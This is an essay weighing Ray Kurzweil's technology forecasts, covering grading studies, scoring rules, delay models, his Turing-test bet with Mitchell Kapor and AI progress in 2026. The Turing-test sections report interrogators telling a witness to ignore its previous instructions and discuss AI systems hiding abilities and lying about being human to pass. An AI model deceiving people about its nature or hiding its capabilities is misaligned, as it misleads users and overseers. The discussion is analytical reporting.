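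Nine volunteers, recruited from the online forum Less Wrong and a Reddit forum about the future, gave 531 ratings. Of these, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% were "false" or "weakly false". A separate group on Youtopia, a site where volunteers earn points, was harsher, with 30% of its ratings in the two true categories and 57% in the two false ones.

With the two-year extension, late predictions had about as much extra time as Kurzweil allowed when he called them "essentially correct", so lateness cannot explain much of the gap between 42% and 86%. Most of the gap must come from how the graders read the statements or from what they knew about the technology.

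The study cannot fully separate those two causes. A commenter suggested showing the graders Kurzweil's evidence and asking them to grade again. This would have shown how many "false" ratings came from not knowing that a product existed, but it was not part of the study. The data were also thin, with about three ratings per statement, and one volunteer, who graded all 172 statements, supplied almost a third of the ratings.

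In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) concluded from the volunteers' results that the predictions were "surprisingly good" but that Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. They thought this cast some doubt on his later predictions. Whether the predictions were surprisingly good depends on how accurate a reader would expect ten-year forecasts to be, which the study did not measure.

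Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 for the predictions about 2019, with much better data. He divided them into 105 statements, and 34 assessors gave 3,078 ratings. They judged the statements against the world as it was in 2019, excluding changes that the pandemic brought in 2020, and allowed no extra time for predictions to come true. About 12% of the ratings were "true", 12% "weakly true", 10% "cannot decide", 15% "weakly false" and 50% "false".

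### Luu's 7%, and his case against Armstrong's totals

The programmer Dan Luu produced the best-known low score in 2022, in a comparison of futurists. He used Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited that list to support the 86% figure. The 147 predictions all came from one book and concerned one year, though Diamandis had presented them as everything Kurzweil had forecast since the 1990s.

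Luu judged 59 of the listed predictions clear enough to grade and found 4 of them (7%) correct. Including some he thought arguable would raise this to 7 of 62 (11%).

Neither figure is a fair estimate of Kurzweil's accuracy across all his work. Wikipedia's editors did not choose the list at random, and editors of such lists tend to prefer striking claims, which fail more often than dull ones. Luu was also the only grader, and he was strict. Kurzweil predicted that massively parallel neural networks and genetic algorithms, which solve problems by imitating natural selection, would be in wide use in 2019. Luu marked this false because the word "and" required both parts to be true. Neural networks were by then handling speech recognition and translation on ordinary phones, so Kurzweil got no credit for the valuable part he had right.

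Luu also declined to grade the forecast that $1,000 would buy a trillion calculations per second by 2009, calling it technically true but too poorly defined to mean anything. If Kurzweil got credit for both items, his score would rise to 6 out of 60, or 10%. A few disputed grades therefore make little difference to the result, but a different rule for compound statements could change it a lot.

Luu also objected that people had quoted the 12% from Armstrong's 2020 results as the share of predictions that came true, when it is a share of all the ratings. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each statement, with 1 as "true" and 5 as "false". Only 3 of the 105 averages rounded to "true", while 32 were 4.5 or higher.

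One of his reasons is that graders could skip statements, which would give some statements more weight than others. This is a minor problem in the 2020 data, because Armstrong received 86% of the 3,570 ratings there would have been if all 34 assessors had graded all 105 statements. The 2013 data had far larger gaps, although the random order gave some protection there.

Luu is right that a share of ratings is not a share of predictions, but his averages are also biased, because they pull every disagreement towards the middle of the scale. If four graders call a statement true and a fifth calls it weakly false, the average is 1.6, which rounds to "weakly true". The same thing happens at the other end of the scale, where half of all the ratings were "false" but only 30% of the statements averaged 4.5 or more. Two-thirds of the statements averaged somewhere between the two ends. Luu's 3 out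 of 105 is therefore a count of the predictions that almost everyone accepted as true, and it is too low as an estimate of how many a typical grader would accept.

Readers can try other rules on the same data, since Armstrong published the average and spread for every statement in *Kurzweil's predictions' individual scores*.

| Assessment | Predictions | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | For 2009, counted as 108 | Himself | 94% correct or essentially correct |
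| Kurzweil, October 2010 | For 2009, counted as 147 | Himself | 86% correct or essentially correct |
| Armstrong, 2012 | For 2009, 10 of 63 paragraphs | Himself | Expected rate of 54% |
| *Assessing Kurzweil*, 2013 | For 2009, 172 statements | 9 volunteers | 42% true or weakly true |
| The same, Youtopia group | For 2009, 171 statements | Youtopia volunteers | 30% true or weakly true |
| Armstrong, 2020 | For 2019, 105 statements | 34 volunteers | 24% true or weakly true |
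| Luu's averages of the 2020 ratings | For 2019, 105 statements | The same 34 | 3% true |
| Luu, 2022 | Wikipedia's list, 59 gradable | Himself | 7% correct |

### One prediction, four scores

One forecast for 2009 shows how honest graders can reach such different totals. Kurzweil wrote that "cables are disappearing" and that pointing devices, microphones, displays, printers and "the occasional keyboard" would use short-distance wireless links.

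By 2009 plenty of people owned wireless mice, keyboards and printers, but many others still used wired ones, and almost every computer display needed a cable.

Kurzweil gave his forecast about disappearing cables a grade of "correct", noting that he had not said they would already be gone. Armstrong called it weakly true in his 2012 sample. Luu marked it wrong and added that cables had not come close to disappearing even by 2022. One of Armstrong's readers judged the forecast's five devices separately and found Kurzweil right about microphones, wrong about displays and mostly wrong about the other three.

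| Method | Reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The trend was towards wireless | 1 out of 1 |
| By sentence | The trend was real, but the devices mostly had cables | 1 out of 2 |
| By clause | The trend and microphones pass, and four kinds of device fail | 2 out of 6 |
| Strict | Displays alone are enough to make it false | 0 out of 1 |

The clause-by-clause score is also disputable. Another reader thought most desktop microphones were still wired headsets, which would lower the score to 1 out of 6.

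The best scoring method depends on how the score will be used. A company deciding in 1999 whether to stop making display cables needed strict scoring, but lenient scoring could have served an investor wondering whether wireless equipment would sell. Scoring each clause separately keeps the most information, but forecasters can raise their score by adding safe details.

Kurzweil's forecast about roads shows how including a safe prediction can raise a forecast's score, whether or not he intended it to. He predicted that by 2009 "intelligent roads" would guide cars on long-distance routes, and that local roads would still be mostly conventional. One of the 2013 graders marked the first part false and the second part true, so the forecast scored 50% even though it was wrong about the only change it predicted.

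Splitting can also work against a forecaster. If three statements depend on a fourth, and the fourth is false, one mistake counts as four. In the 2020 study, the graders were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they marked false. All five concerned virtual reality and lifelike remote presence, so Kurzweil was in effect marked wrong five times for one mistake.

### Percentages without difficulty

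Even a perfect count of correct predictions wouldn't measure how hard they were to make. Suppose one forecaster makes 100 predictions that well-informed people consider 90% likely, and 80 come true. Another makes 100 predictions that the same people consider 10% likely, and 30 come true. The first forecaster has the higher score, but was right less often than those people expected. The second was right three times as often as they expected, and would be far more useful to listen to.

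Nobody can calculate equivalent figures for Kurzweil, partly because he attached no probabilities to his predictions. Without them, we can't measure his calibration, which is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often he is right. A 42% success rate on his predictions for 2009 would show severe overconfidence if he was 95% sure of each one, but nearly perfect calibration if he was offering a scenario and would have given each detail a 40% chance. His unhedged sentences suggest the first reading, as does the 86% score he later gave himself.

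Some of the statements were also very safe. Under Armstrong's rules, "computers will get faster" counted as a true prediction. In the 2020 study, the statement with the best average rating, 1.3, was that the human underclass would still be an issue in 2019. Armstrong defended it because many people in 1999 had expected utopian changes, but it was still a forecast that an existing problem would continue. Another statement was that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions. Readers pointed out that scientists had known this long before 1999.

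Luu thinks that this is the general pattern, and that Kurzweil's correct predictions were mostly the boring ones. His examples include the forecasts that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which restore some hearing, would be widely used. He argues that a forecaster should not get credit for boldness if only the safe forecasts succeed. But Luu did not sort the whole list into bold and safe predictions, so this is an impression. His treatment of the neural-network forecast also shows that strict scoring can hide a bold success.

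It is hard to judge in hindsight how difficult a forecast was. Kurzweil often gets credit for predicting, in 1990, a society of portable computers connected to worldwide networks. Rennie points out that France had been giving away terminals for its Minitel network since 1981, and that by 1987 people there were using almost three million of them to look up phone numbers and chat with strangers. Rennie accepts that these precedents do not make the forecast wrong, but they make it less surprising, because Kurzweil was predicting the spread of something that already existed. Still, similar American services were struggling in the late 1980s, so success on that scale was far from certain.

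Comparing Kurzweil with other forecasters would help more than arguing over examples, but none of these studies graded another forecaster's 1999 predictions by the same rules. Armstrong wrote that even a 30% success rate is much better than chance, since a detailed prediction can fail in many more ways than it can succeed. That is probably true, but random guessing is a low standard that any informed adult in 1999 would have beaten. One commenter said there was no decent way to establish a base rate for such varied statements.

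Readers of the two earlier studies proposed asking non-experts, before the target date, which of Kurzweil's predictions they agreed with, and then comparing their success with his. One reader replied that they had marked agreement and disagreement in the margins of the 1999 book as a high-school student, and offered to look for the copy. Such notes would have been a useful but imperfect baseline, because judging a prediction is easier than thinking of it. Readers also proposed giving some graders the opposite of each prediction. If the shares of graders who accepted a statement and its opposite added up to more than 100%, the excess would show how much of Kurzweil's score came from graders' willingness to agree with vague statements.

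### Two results that survive the disputes

Armstrong's studies are the only ones here that grade both target years in a similar way, and the 2019 predictions did worse than the 2009 ones. Ratings on the true side fell from 42% to 24%, and those on the false side rose from 46% to 65%. The 2019 predictions also did worse than the 2009 predictions did when the harsher Youtopia group graded those. Different volunteers and the two extra years given to the 2009 predictions may explain some of the drop. Luu's four hits are too few to divide between the years, so they neither confirm nor contradict the decline.

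Kurzweil graded his own forecasts too generously according to every independent method. Even if every "cannot decide" rating in the main 2013 group counted as a hit, his score for 2009 would be 54%, the same as Armstrong's estimate from the sample of ten. To reach the 86% he gave himself, about 70% of the "false" and "weakly false" ratings would also have to count as hits.

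## Where was he right, where wrong, and how late?

Kurzweil's forecasts for 2019 did much better on some subjects than others. The five statements that every grader marked false all describe virtual presence or touch. He predicted that phone calls would project three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake a distant caller for someone in the room. He also expected booths that reproduced every sensation of touch. He called this environment "widely available and fully convincing", and thought people would often prefer it for sex even with a human partner nearby.

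The two statements rated most accurate averaged 1.3 and 1.4, on a scale where 1 is true and 5 is false. One concerns the continuing underclass. The other is that people try to protect their privacy with near-unbreakable encryption, while databases still record almost everything they do. Armstrong thought the privacy forecast was far from trivial in 1999.

The table groups some forecasts from the "2019" chapter of *The Age of Spiritual Machines* by subject. Neither the grouping nor the verdicts for late 2026 come from Armstrong's graders.

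| Subject | True or mostly true in late 2026 | Still false in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software and AI | Good speech translation between common languages; relationships with automated personalities | A simulated person in the vast majority of transactions; simulated teachers for most learning |
| Computer hardware | Thin, sharp hand-held displays that weigh a few ounces | Widespread nanotube circuits; no more disk drives; keyboards rare |
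| Virtual reality and touch | Meetings that don't require people to be in the same place | Convincing touch at a distance; routine three-dimensional phone calls |
| Medicine | Watches that detect some illnesses; effective hearing implants | Paraplegic people routinely climbing stairs; ageing largely understood |
| Work and society | Continuing disputes over privacy and the underclass | Automated driving on nearly all roads; workers who spend most of their time learning |

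In 2020, one reader of Armstrong's studies similarly thought that Kurzweil had overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but had done much better on software. Speech recognition, live captions and machine translation had become good only in the previous few years, and the reader doubted that anyone extending the trends in 1999 language software would have predicted this improvement. If the reader is right, Kurzweil deserves some credit for these forecasts even where they came true late.

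Kurzweil's medical forecasts had some modest successes. For example, he expected retinal implants to exist by 2019 but to help only a small percentage of blind people. His bolder claims did badly. *Machines of Loving Grace* reports that in 2009 he expected that technology could return him to a biological age of forty by 2024.

A prediction's subject explains only part of the pattern, though. Another reader ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying factors behind many scores, on the 2019 ratings. The largest factor explained only 14% of the variation and the next 11%. Every row of the table also has failures, including software. Many of the software failures are predictions about what most people would do, which depends on more than the quality of the software.

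### Six forecasts in their original words

Chess is Kurzweil's clearest success. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the world champion, and IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Kurzweil gives his deadline as 1998 and *Machines of Loving Grace* gives it as 2000, but the win came before both dates. Chess suited his method unusually well because a program's strength has a numerical rating, faster computers raise that rating, and the best human players improve only slowly.

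It is less clear whether his drone forecast was right. In 1999 he predicted that by 2009 warfare would be "dominated by unmanned intelligent airborne devices", many of them the size of small birds or smaller. *Machines of Loving Grace* credits him with a much weaker prediction, that drones would be commonplace in war by 2009, which came true. American drones were flying over Iraq and Afghanistan that year, but the United States also had well over 100,000 troops on the ground there.

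The forecast has looked better since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. By 2025 Ukrainian officials attributed most casualties on both sides to drones, many of them small and cheap. But human pilots still steer most of these drones, and soldiers still hold trenches, whereas Kurzweil expected people to be "far removed from the scene of battle". The forecast came only partly true, and about fifteen years late.

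In his predictions for 2019, Kurzweil wrote, "Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are now a prevalent form of computing circuitry." Carbon nanotubes are tiny cylinders of carbon that can serve as transistors. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional* describes a 2017 prototype with more than two million nanotube transistors and more than a million memory cells, in three layers on top of a silicon circuit. But commercial processors in late 2026 still use silicon. Kurzweil was wrong about nanotubes but partly right about three-dimensional circuitry, because manufacturers now stack silicon chips, especially memory.

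He has forecast self-driving cars several times. In 1990 he expected a "cybernetic chauffeur" by about 2000. In 2012 he admitted that this was wrong, though "not all wrong" given Google's work on such cars. In the 1999 book, he moved automated long-distance driving to 2009. He wrote that by 2019 automated systems would be "highly reliable" and working on nearly all roads, and that people would no longer be allowed to drive on highways.

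As of late 2026, the claim about reliability has good support, but the claim about nearly all roads is false. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs a paid driverless service, and by its own analyses its cars have had far fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But they serve only some cities. Kurzweil also expected highways to come first and local roads last, but Waymo carried passengers on city streets for years before it took them onto freeways.

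Kurzweil's predictions about translation came true closer to their dates. For 2009 he predicted that telephones translating speech would be "commonly used for many language pairs". He concedes that none were on sale as of June 2009, but points out that translation apps were popular on smartphones by December. That shows the technology existed, but he had predicted common use. In the book, Molly, a fictional woman speaking from 2009, complains that these phones constantly make mistakes. For 2019 he predicted "high-quality speech-to-speech language translation for most common language pairs", routinely available. By late 2026 this is true, and phones from Apple, Google and Samsung can translate a call as it happens.

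He also wrote that by 2019 people would be starting "relationships with automated personalities as companions, teachers, caretakers, and lovers". This was defensible in 2019, since the companion app Replika had been available for two years. It is plainly true now, when many people turn to chatbots for company and advice.

### Is he right but early?

Several of these forecasts came true late, so Kurzweil's defenders can argue that he predicts the right developments but expects them too soon. This defence is useful only if they specify how late he tends to be, because different kinds of lateness imply very different dates for the Singularity.

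Suppose a forecast Kurzweil made in 1999 for 2009 came true in 2019. One explanation is that everything arrives ten years after his date. Another is that the world moves at half the speed he expects, so a change he expected in ten years takes twenty. Both fit this forecast, but the second implies a longer delay for forecasts that look further ahead.

| Forecast | Made in | His date | With a ten-year delay | At half speed |
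|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2009" chapter | 1999 | 2009 | 2019 | 2019 |
| "2019" chapter | 1999 | 2019 | 2029 | 2039 |
| Human-level AI | 1999 | 2029 | 2039 | 2059 |
| Singularity | 2005 | 2045 | 2055 | 2085 |

If Kurzweil's forecasts are late by a fixed number of years, the Singularity would come after 2045 but still by 2066, forty years from today. If progress runs at half the speed he predicted, it would come almost two decades after 2066.

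A fixed delay and half-speed progress would also come from different mistakes. Kurzweil's predictions would be late by a fixed number of years if he had the rate of progress right but the target wrong, for example by underestimating how much computation a task needs. If he had the target right but progress ran at half the rate he expected, the delay would grow with every year he looked ahead.

It is too early for a full test, because even a ten-year delay would give the 2019 forecasts until 2029. The evidence so far is against a fixed ten-year delay for the whole chapter, since nanotube circuits, convincing virtual touch and automated driving on nearly all roads would all have to become normal within about three years. It is harder to rule out that progress is running at half the speed Kurzweil expected. In that case, late 2026 would resemble the world he expected in about 2013, and most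 of the 2019 forecasts should still be false.

Another test is how late individual forecasts were. The table shows the delay for some of them, and the time each one took divided by the time Kurzweil allowed. Some of the arrival dates are rough judgements. One row covers his prediction that by 2009 a company west of the Mississippi and north of the Mason–Dixon line would be worth more than a trillion dollars. Amazon, in Seattle, first passed that mark in 2018.

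| Forecast | Made in | Due | Came true | Years late | Time taken ÷ time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer beats chess champion | 1990 | 1998 | 1997 | 1 early | 0.9 |
| Trillion-dollar company | 1999 | 2009 | 2018 | 9 | 1.9 |
| Drones dominate warfare | 1999 | 2009 | About 2024, in part | 15 | 2.5 |
| Self-driving cars | 1990 | About 2000 | 2020, around Phoenix | 20 | 3.0 |
| Nanotube circuits prevalent | 1999 | 2019 | Not yet | 7 or more | Over 1.3 |

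If Kurzweil's forecasts were all late by the same amount, the "years late" column would show roughly the same number in every row. If events took twice as long as he predicted, the last column would stay close to 2. The trillion-dollar company fits both patterns, while chess and cars fit neither. Five forecasts picked for their clear outcomes can't establish an average, but they do show that no single correction works for all of them.

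The claim among futurists that Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 had come true by 2019 is doubtful. Armstrong's volunteers never graded those forecasts against conditions in 2019. Some had plausibly come true by then, such as people reading mostly on screens, but people still did not dictate most of their text, and cars did not follow control sensors in the highway.

One reader of the 2020 study gave a 15% chance that Kurzweil's predictions come true ten years late and a 25% chance that progress moves at half the speed he predicted, which leaves 60% for everything else. Armstrong expected no consistent delay, and thought that some predictions would turn out right, some premature and some wrong.

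There are good reasons to agree with him. The forecasts depend on different things, so there is no reason to expect them all to be late by the same amount. Computer chess mainly needed faster computers and good programming. Self-driving cars also had to cope with rare events on the road and satisfy regulators. Nanotubes have to beat silicon, which kept improving while researchers worked on its replacement. If silicon stays good enough, manufacturers may never switch, and the nanotube forecast would be wrong rather than late.

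### When does "not yet" become "no"?

Armstrong pointed out that many of the predictions stay true once they become true. Kurzweil's score should therefore rise as long as technology keeps advancing and no disaster intervenes. If graders allow unlimited time, he could eventually be right about almost everything that is physically possible and that people want, but so could anyone who made the same list with worse dates.

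A grader can avoid this by fixing the allowance in advance, using the two explanations for his lateness to set deadlines. If most of the 2019 forecasts are still false at the end of 2029, the ten-year delay has failed as a general rule, and if most are still false at the end of 2039, the half-speed explanation has failed too. Anyone who then proposes a longer delay should have to say which forecasts it covers and by what date they must come true.

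The dates matter even more for his two main forecasts. Many people who doubt that human-level AI will arrive by 2029 still expect it eventually, so Kurzweil's view differs from theirs mainly in its date. He has barely changed his date for the Singularity. According to Nautilus' *Ray Kurzweil Still Lives in Utopia*, he said 2045 in 2005, and his 2024 book says some time in the 2040s, which is slightly looser but no later.

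### Possible is not the same as normal

Some of Kurzweil's forecasts failed even though the technology arrived. He expected keyboards to be rare by 2019, with people mostly talking and gesturing to their computers. Speech recognition is now very good, but people still type, partly because typing is quiet, private and easy to correct.

Teaching software shows the same gap. Kurzweil predicted that most learning would happen through simulated teachers. *Kurzweil's Bad Predictions About 2019* (2019) rejects this forecast because nobody could download a history teacher and talk to it as they would to a human one. In late 2026 anyone with a phone can hold that kind of conversation with a chatbot, but most schoolchildren still learn mainly from people in classrooms.

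Remote teaching is the best example, because adoption changed suddenly while the technology stayed almost the same. Kurzweil predicted that in 2019 human teachers would often not be near their students. Video lessons were possible that year, but few schools relied on them. The COVID-19 pandemic closed schools across most of the world in 2020, and many moved their lessons online within weeks. Zoom, a video-meeting company, counted 10 million daily meeting participants in December 2019 and 300 million in April 2020.

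In the comments on *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, one reader said the remote-learning forecasts would have done better if they had named 2020 instead of 2019. Another replied that they would still have failed, because Kurzweil was describing normal life and remote learning in 2020 was a temporary response to an emergency. The second reader was right about schools, which mostly went back to classrooms when they could. Office work changed more permanently, and many employees still work from home part of the week.

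Kurzweil wrote that most meetings in 2019 would "not require physical proximity". Taken literally, this means that most meetings could be held remotely, which was probably true. If he meant that most would be held remotely, he was wrong.

Trends in computing power can help forecast what machines will be able to do. They are much less useful for predicting what people will choose, what regulators will allow or what an emergency will force on everyone. Forecasting human-level AI is mainly a matter of predicting what machines will be able to do. A Singularity-scale transition would also require people to hand over most production and decisions to machines, or machines that can take over without their consent. Slow adoption could delay the transition for years after the technology is ready, as it did with remote teaching. Under pressure, adoption could also be very fast, as it was with online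 lessons in 2020 and drones in Ukraine.

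## Is human-level AI by 2029 on course?

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is three years away. He has kept that date since 1999, and the rest of his predicted transition to the Singularity follows from it, so his credibility depends on this forecast far more than on his forecasts about keyboards or nanotubes.

### What he said, and what he says now

In his 1999 book, Kurzweil predicted that computers in 2029 would routinely pass apparently valid forms of the Turing test, but that people would still argue about whether machine intelligence equals human intelligence in all its diversity. He had fewer reservations in his 2005 book. In a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he expected computers to pass the test by the end of the 2020s and treated a pass as a sign of intelligence "indistinguishable from that of biological humans".

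In June 2024 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Kurzweil had moved his 2029 date for AGI, perhaps to 2032. Kurzweil sent a correction, which Marcus published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024). Kurzweil said he had neither revised nor redefined the prediction, and that AGI still meant AI that can perform any cognitive task an educated human can. He said writing as well as the best human poets was a higher bar and might take longer. In January 2026 he stood by 2029 again, but described AGI as expertise in thousands of fields, plus the ability to combine insights from all of them.

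Those are three different standards. A machine might converse convincingly for two hours and still be unable to do an accountant's job for a month, and no educated human is an expert in thousands of fields. In 2005 it was reasonable to use the Turing test as a stand-in for the other two, because nobody knew how to build a machine that could converse convincingly without general intelligence, as language models now do.

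Kurzweil's date was unusually early when he gave it. By his own account, reproduced on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, Stanford responded by holding a conference of several hundred AI experts in 2000. About 80% agreed that AGI would come, but they thought it would take a hundred years. This is his recollection, not a published survey, but later forecasts also suggest that his date was much earlier than most people expected. The estimate on the forecasting site Metaculus for "weakly general" AI, an easier target than his, was 2050 in early 2020, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. It later fell to 2042, and about a year after that to January 2026, which proved too early.

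Unlike most of Kurzweil's predictions, this one has a record of what other people expected at the time, so nobody could dismiss a success in 2029 as a safe guess.

### The wager with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil made his $20,000 bet with Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus, in 2002. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil wins. Kapor argued that people learn by living in bodies, and that a machine without that experience would be recognizable as a machine.

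*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules of the bet. Three judges each hold separate two-hour text conversations with four candidates, one computer and three people the judges don't know, so a single trial takes 24 hours of interviews. All four candidates try to seem human and may invent their life stories.

Kurzweil wins the bet if a computer meets two conditions before the end of 2029. At least two of the three judges must call it human. Each judge also ranks the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three human candidates.

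The rules require at least three trials per session but don't specify how many the computer must pass, which could decide the bet. Suppose the computer imitates a human perfectly, so that each judge ranks the four candidates at random and names the lowest one as the machine. It would pass a single trial only 56% of the time. Over three trials, it would succeed 92% of the time if it needed one pass, 59% if it needed two, and 18% if it needed all three. A committee made up of Kurzweil and Kapor (or their nominees) and a neutral third person will have to settle the point.

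### Why the short tests don't settle it

AI systems have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), psychology students and paid online workers played 1,023 rounds. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and an AI at the same time for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person.

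Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real human in 73% of its rounds, and Meta's Llama 3.1 in 56%. Both models were told to act as an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without that persona, their rates were only 36% and 38%. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23% of its rounds, which shows that they could often spot a weak machine.

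*The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) objected that exchanges of a few minutes are too short to expose weaknesses in long-term coherence or abstract reasoning. In response to such criticism, Jones and Bergen ran a 15-minute version, in which the newer GPT-5 won 59% of the time and Llama 56%. In five-minute tests with the same kind of online workers, Llama had won 65% of the time. The extra time may have helped the interrogators a little, though the drop could also be due to chance.

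The wager gives each judge eight times that long with each candidate, and the committee will choose judges who want to catch the machine. Most of Jones and Bergen's interrogators made small talk. Only 12% asked questions that tested knowledge or reasoning, and the most successful interrogators typed something strange or told the witness to ignore its previous instructions. Jones and Bergen say that tests of an hour or more and tests with expert judges remain to be done.

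It isn't clear how much expertise would help judges detect an AI. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* reports that people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them. But *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), in which a leading model passed a test in Finnish, attributes its success partly to the judges' mistaken beliefs about what such a model could do. Judges would probably do better if they knew exactly where current models fail, though knowing a little about chatbots may not help. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), where several people and AIs talked together, human evaluators were right 72% of the time. The AIs were recognizable partly because their messages were more than three times as long as people's, which developers could easily fix.

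Kapor's main argument has fared badly so far. Questions about human experience were among the least effective that Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked, probably because the models had learned from so much writing about subjects such as love and the weather.

Kurzweil has not claimed that his prediction came true early. In 2014 the organisers of a contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a teenage boy, had passed the Turing test. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that Kurzweil published a conversation with the bot to show how poor it was, and that he expected a long period of dubious claims.

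### An honest machine could lose the bet

A machine could be intelligent enough to pass the Turing test and still fail, because developers train commercial models to say that they are AI. Jones and Bergen note that a model without any prompt would lose by admitting it. A very capable model also has to hide its abilities. In their experiments, ignorance was one of the better clues that a witness was human, since interrogators reasoned that an AI would have known the answer.

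Traders on the prediction market Manifold have argued about Kurzweil's wager with Kapor in the comments on *AGI When?*. One thinks Kurzweil should lose by the letter of the rules, because nobody will ever train an AI to lie as well as the wager requires. The trader also suggests that either man might concede. Kapor could do so if he came to believe that AI was intelligent enough, even if no machine had taken the test.

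That trader is probably too confident. The persona in Jones and Bergen's experiments was only a set of written instructions, and it worked on commercial models. Anyone can download Llama and train it further, so someone could build an imitator without a leading company's help. Kurzweil or his nominee can also choose the computer and call a session before 2029, if he finds the money for it. The two men can even amend the rules if the rules prove inconsistent with Turing's aim of detecting human-level intelligence.

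The latest available odds on Kurzweil's bet are a year old. Forecasters answering Barnett's (2020) Metaculus question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, gave him an 85% chance in October 2025. Traders on Manifold's *Which AI model will first pass the Longbets version* gave him 52% in November 2025.

Metaculus forecasters were not consistent either. In the same month as the 85% figure, their median date on Metaculus' *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (2022) was May 2029. That implies only a little more than a 50% chance that an AI will pass a test much like the wager's by the end of 2029. Different people answered the two questions, and some may have expected Kapor to concede. A probability between 50% and 85% seems fair for the wager, but much of the doubt is about procedure rather than what AI will be able to do.

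### What AI could do by late 2026

The strongest evidence for Kurzweil's date comes from mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, and a computer has checked it. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November.

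Hardly anyone expected this so soon. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Experts in another survey were more optimistic, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or help substantially, by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

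Mathematics is unusually favourable for AI, though, because a computer can check a proof line by line, and the work in most desk jobs can't be checked that way. A system can therefore make thousands of attempts at a proof and keep the one that works.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, has also risen quickly. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year for two years. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous best and ahead of the earlier trend. But no score on the index represents human-level AI, so it can measure how fast AI is improving but not how far it is from that level.

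The Remote Labor Index is closer to what Kurzweil predicted. It tests AI agents on real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported a score of 2.5% for the best agent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. If the odds of success grew by the same factor again over the next thirteen months, the score would be about 95% at the end of 2027. However, two scores are too few to establish a trend, and the projects that agents still fail are presumably the harder ones.

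The best agent still falls short of a professional on nearly 59% of the projects. The next two models in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, fall short on about 79%.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, also from November 2026, reports a more sobering result. Epoch AI tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. Graders scored the work by hand against that standard, giving Fable 5.2 an average of about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on the capabilities index. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

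These weaknesses matter for the 2029 forecast because they concern judgement. A company can't hand a job to a system that doesn't detect its own poor work, even if most of its work is good. The study covers one small organisation with demanding standards, and two Claude models did reach a contractor's level in analysing a data centre. But its tasks are close to the test proposed at the start, which was whether employers could hand over desk jobs without fixing the results. By that standard, AI in late 2026 is not at human level, and it would have to get there in three years for Kurzweil to be right.

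### Forecasts that disagree by twenty years

Some people think AGI has already arrived, including Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said so in March 2026. Fortune's *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* (2026) responded that no one can agree on what the term means. The other forecasts in the table are for later dates, and each uses its own definition.

| Forecaster | Forecast made | What has to happen | Central date |
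|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | June 2024 | AI performs any cognitive task an educated human can | By 2029 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes a fixed set of tests | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general" AI | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | November 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | February 2026 | AI fully automates coding | 2029 or early 2030s |
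| Dwarkesh Patel | November 2026 | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Ege Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 |
| LEAP superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals in every desk occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| LEAP experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The last two rows come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Murphy and colleagues run. It surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a strict definition, which requires a commercially available system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the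 cost of human labour.

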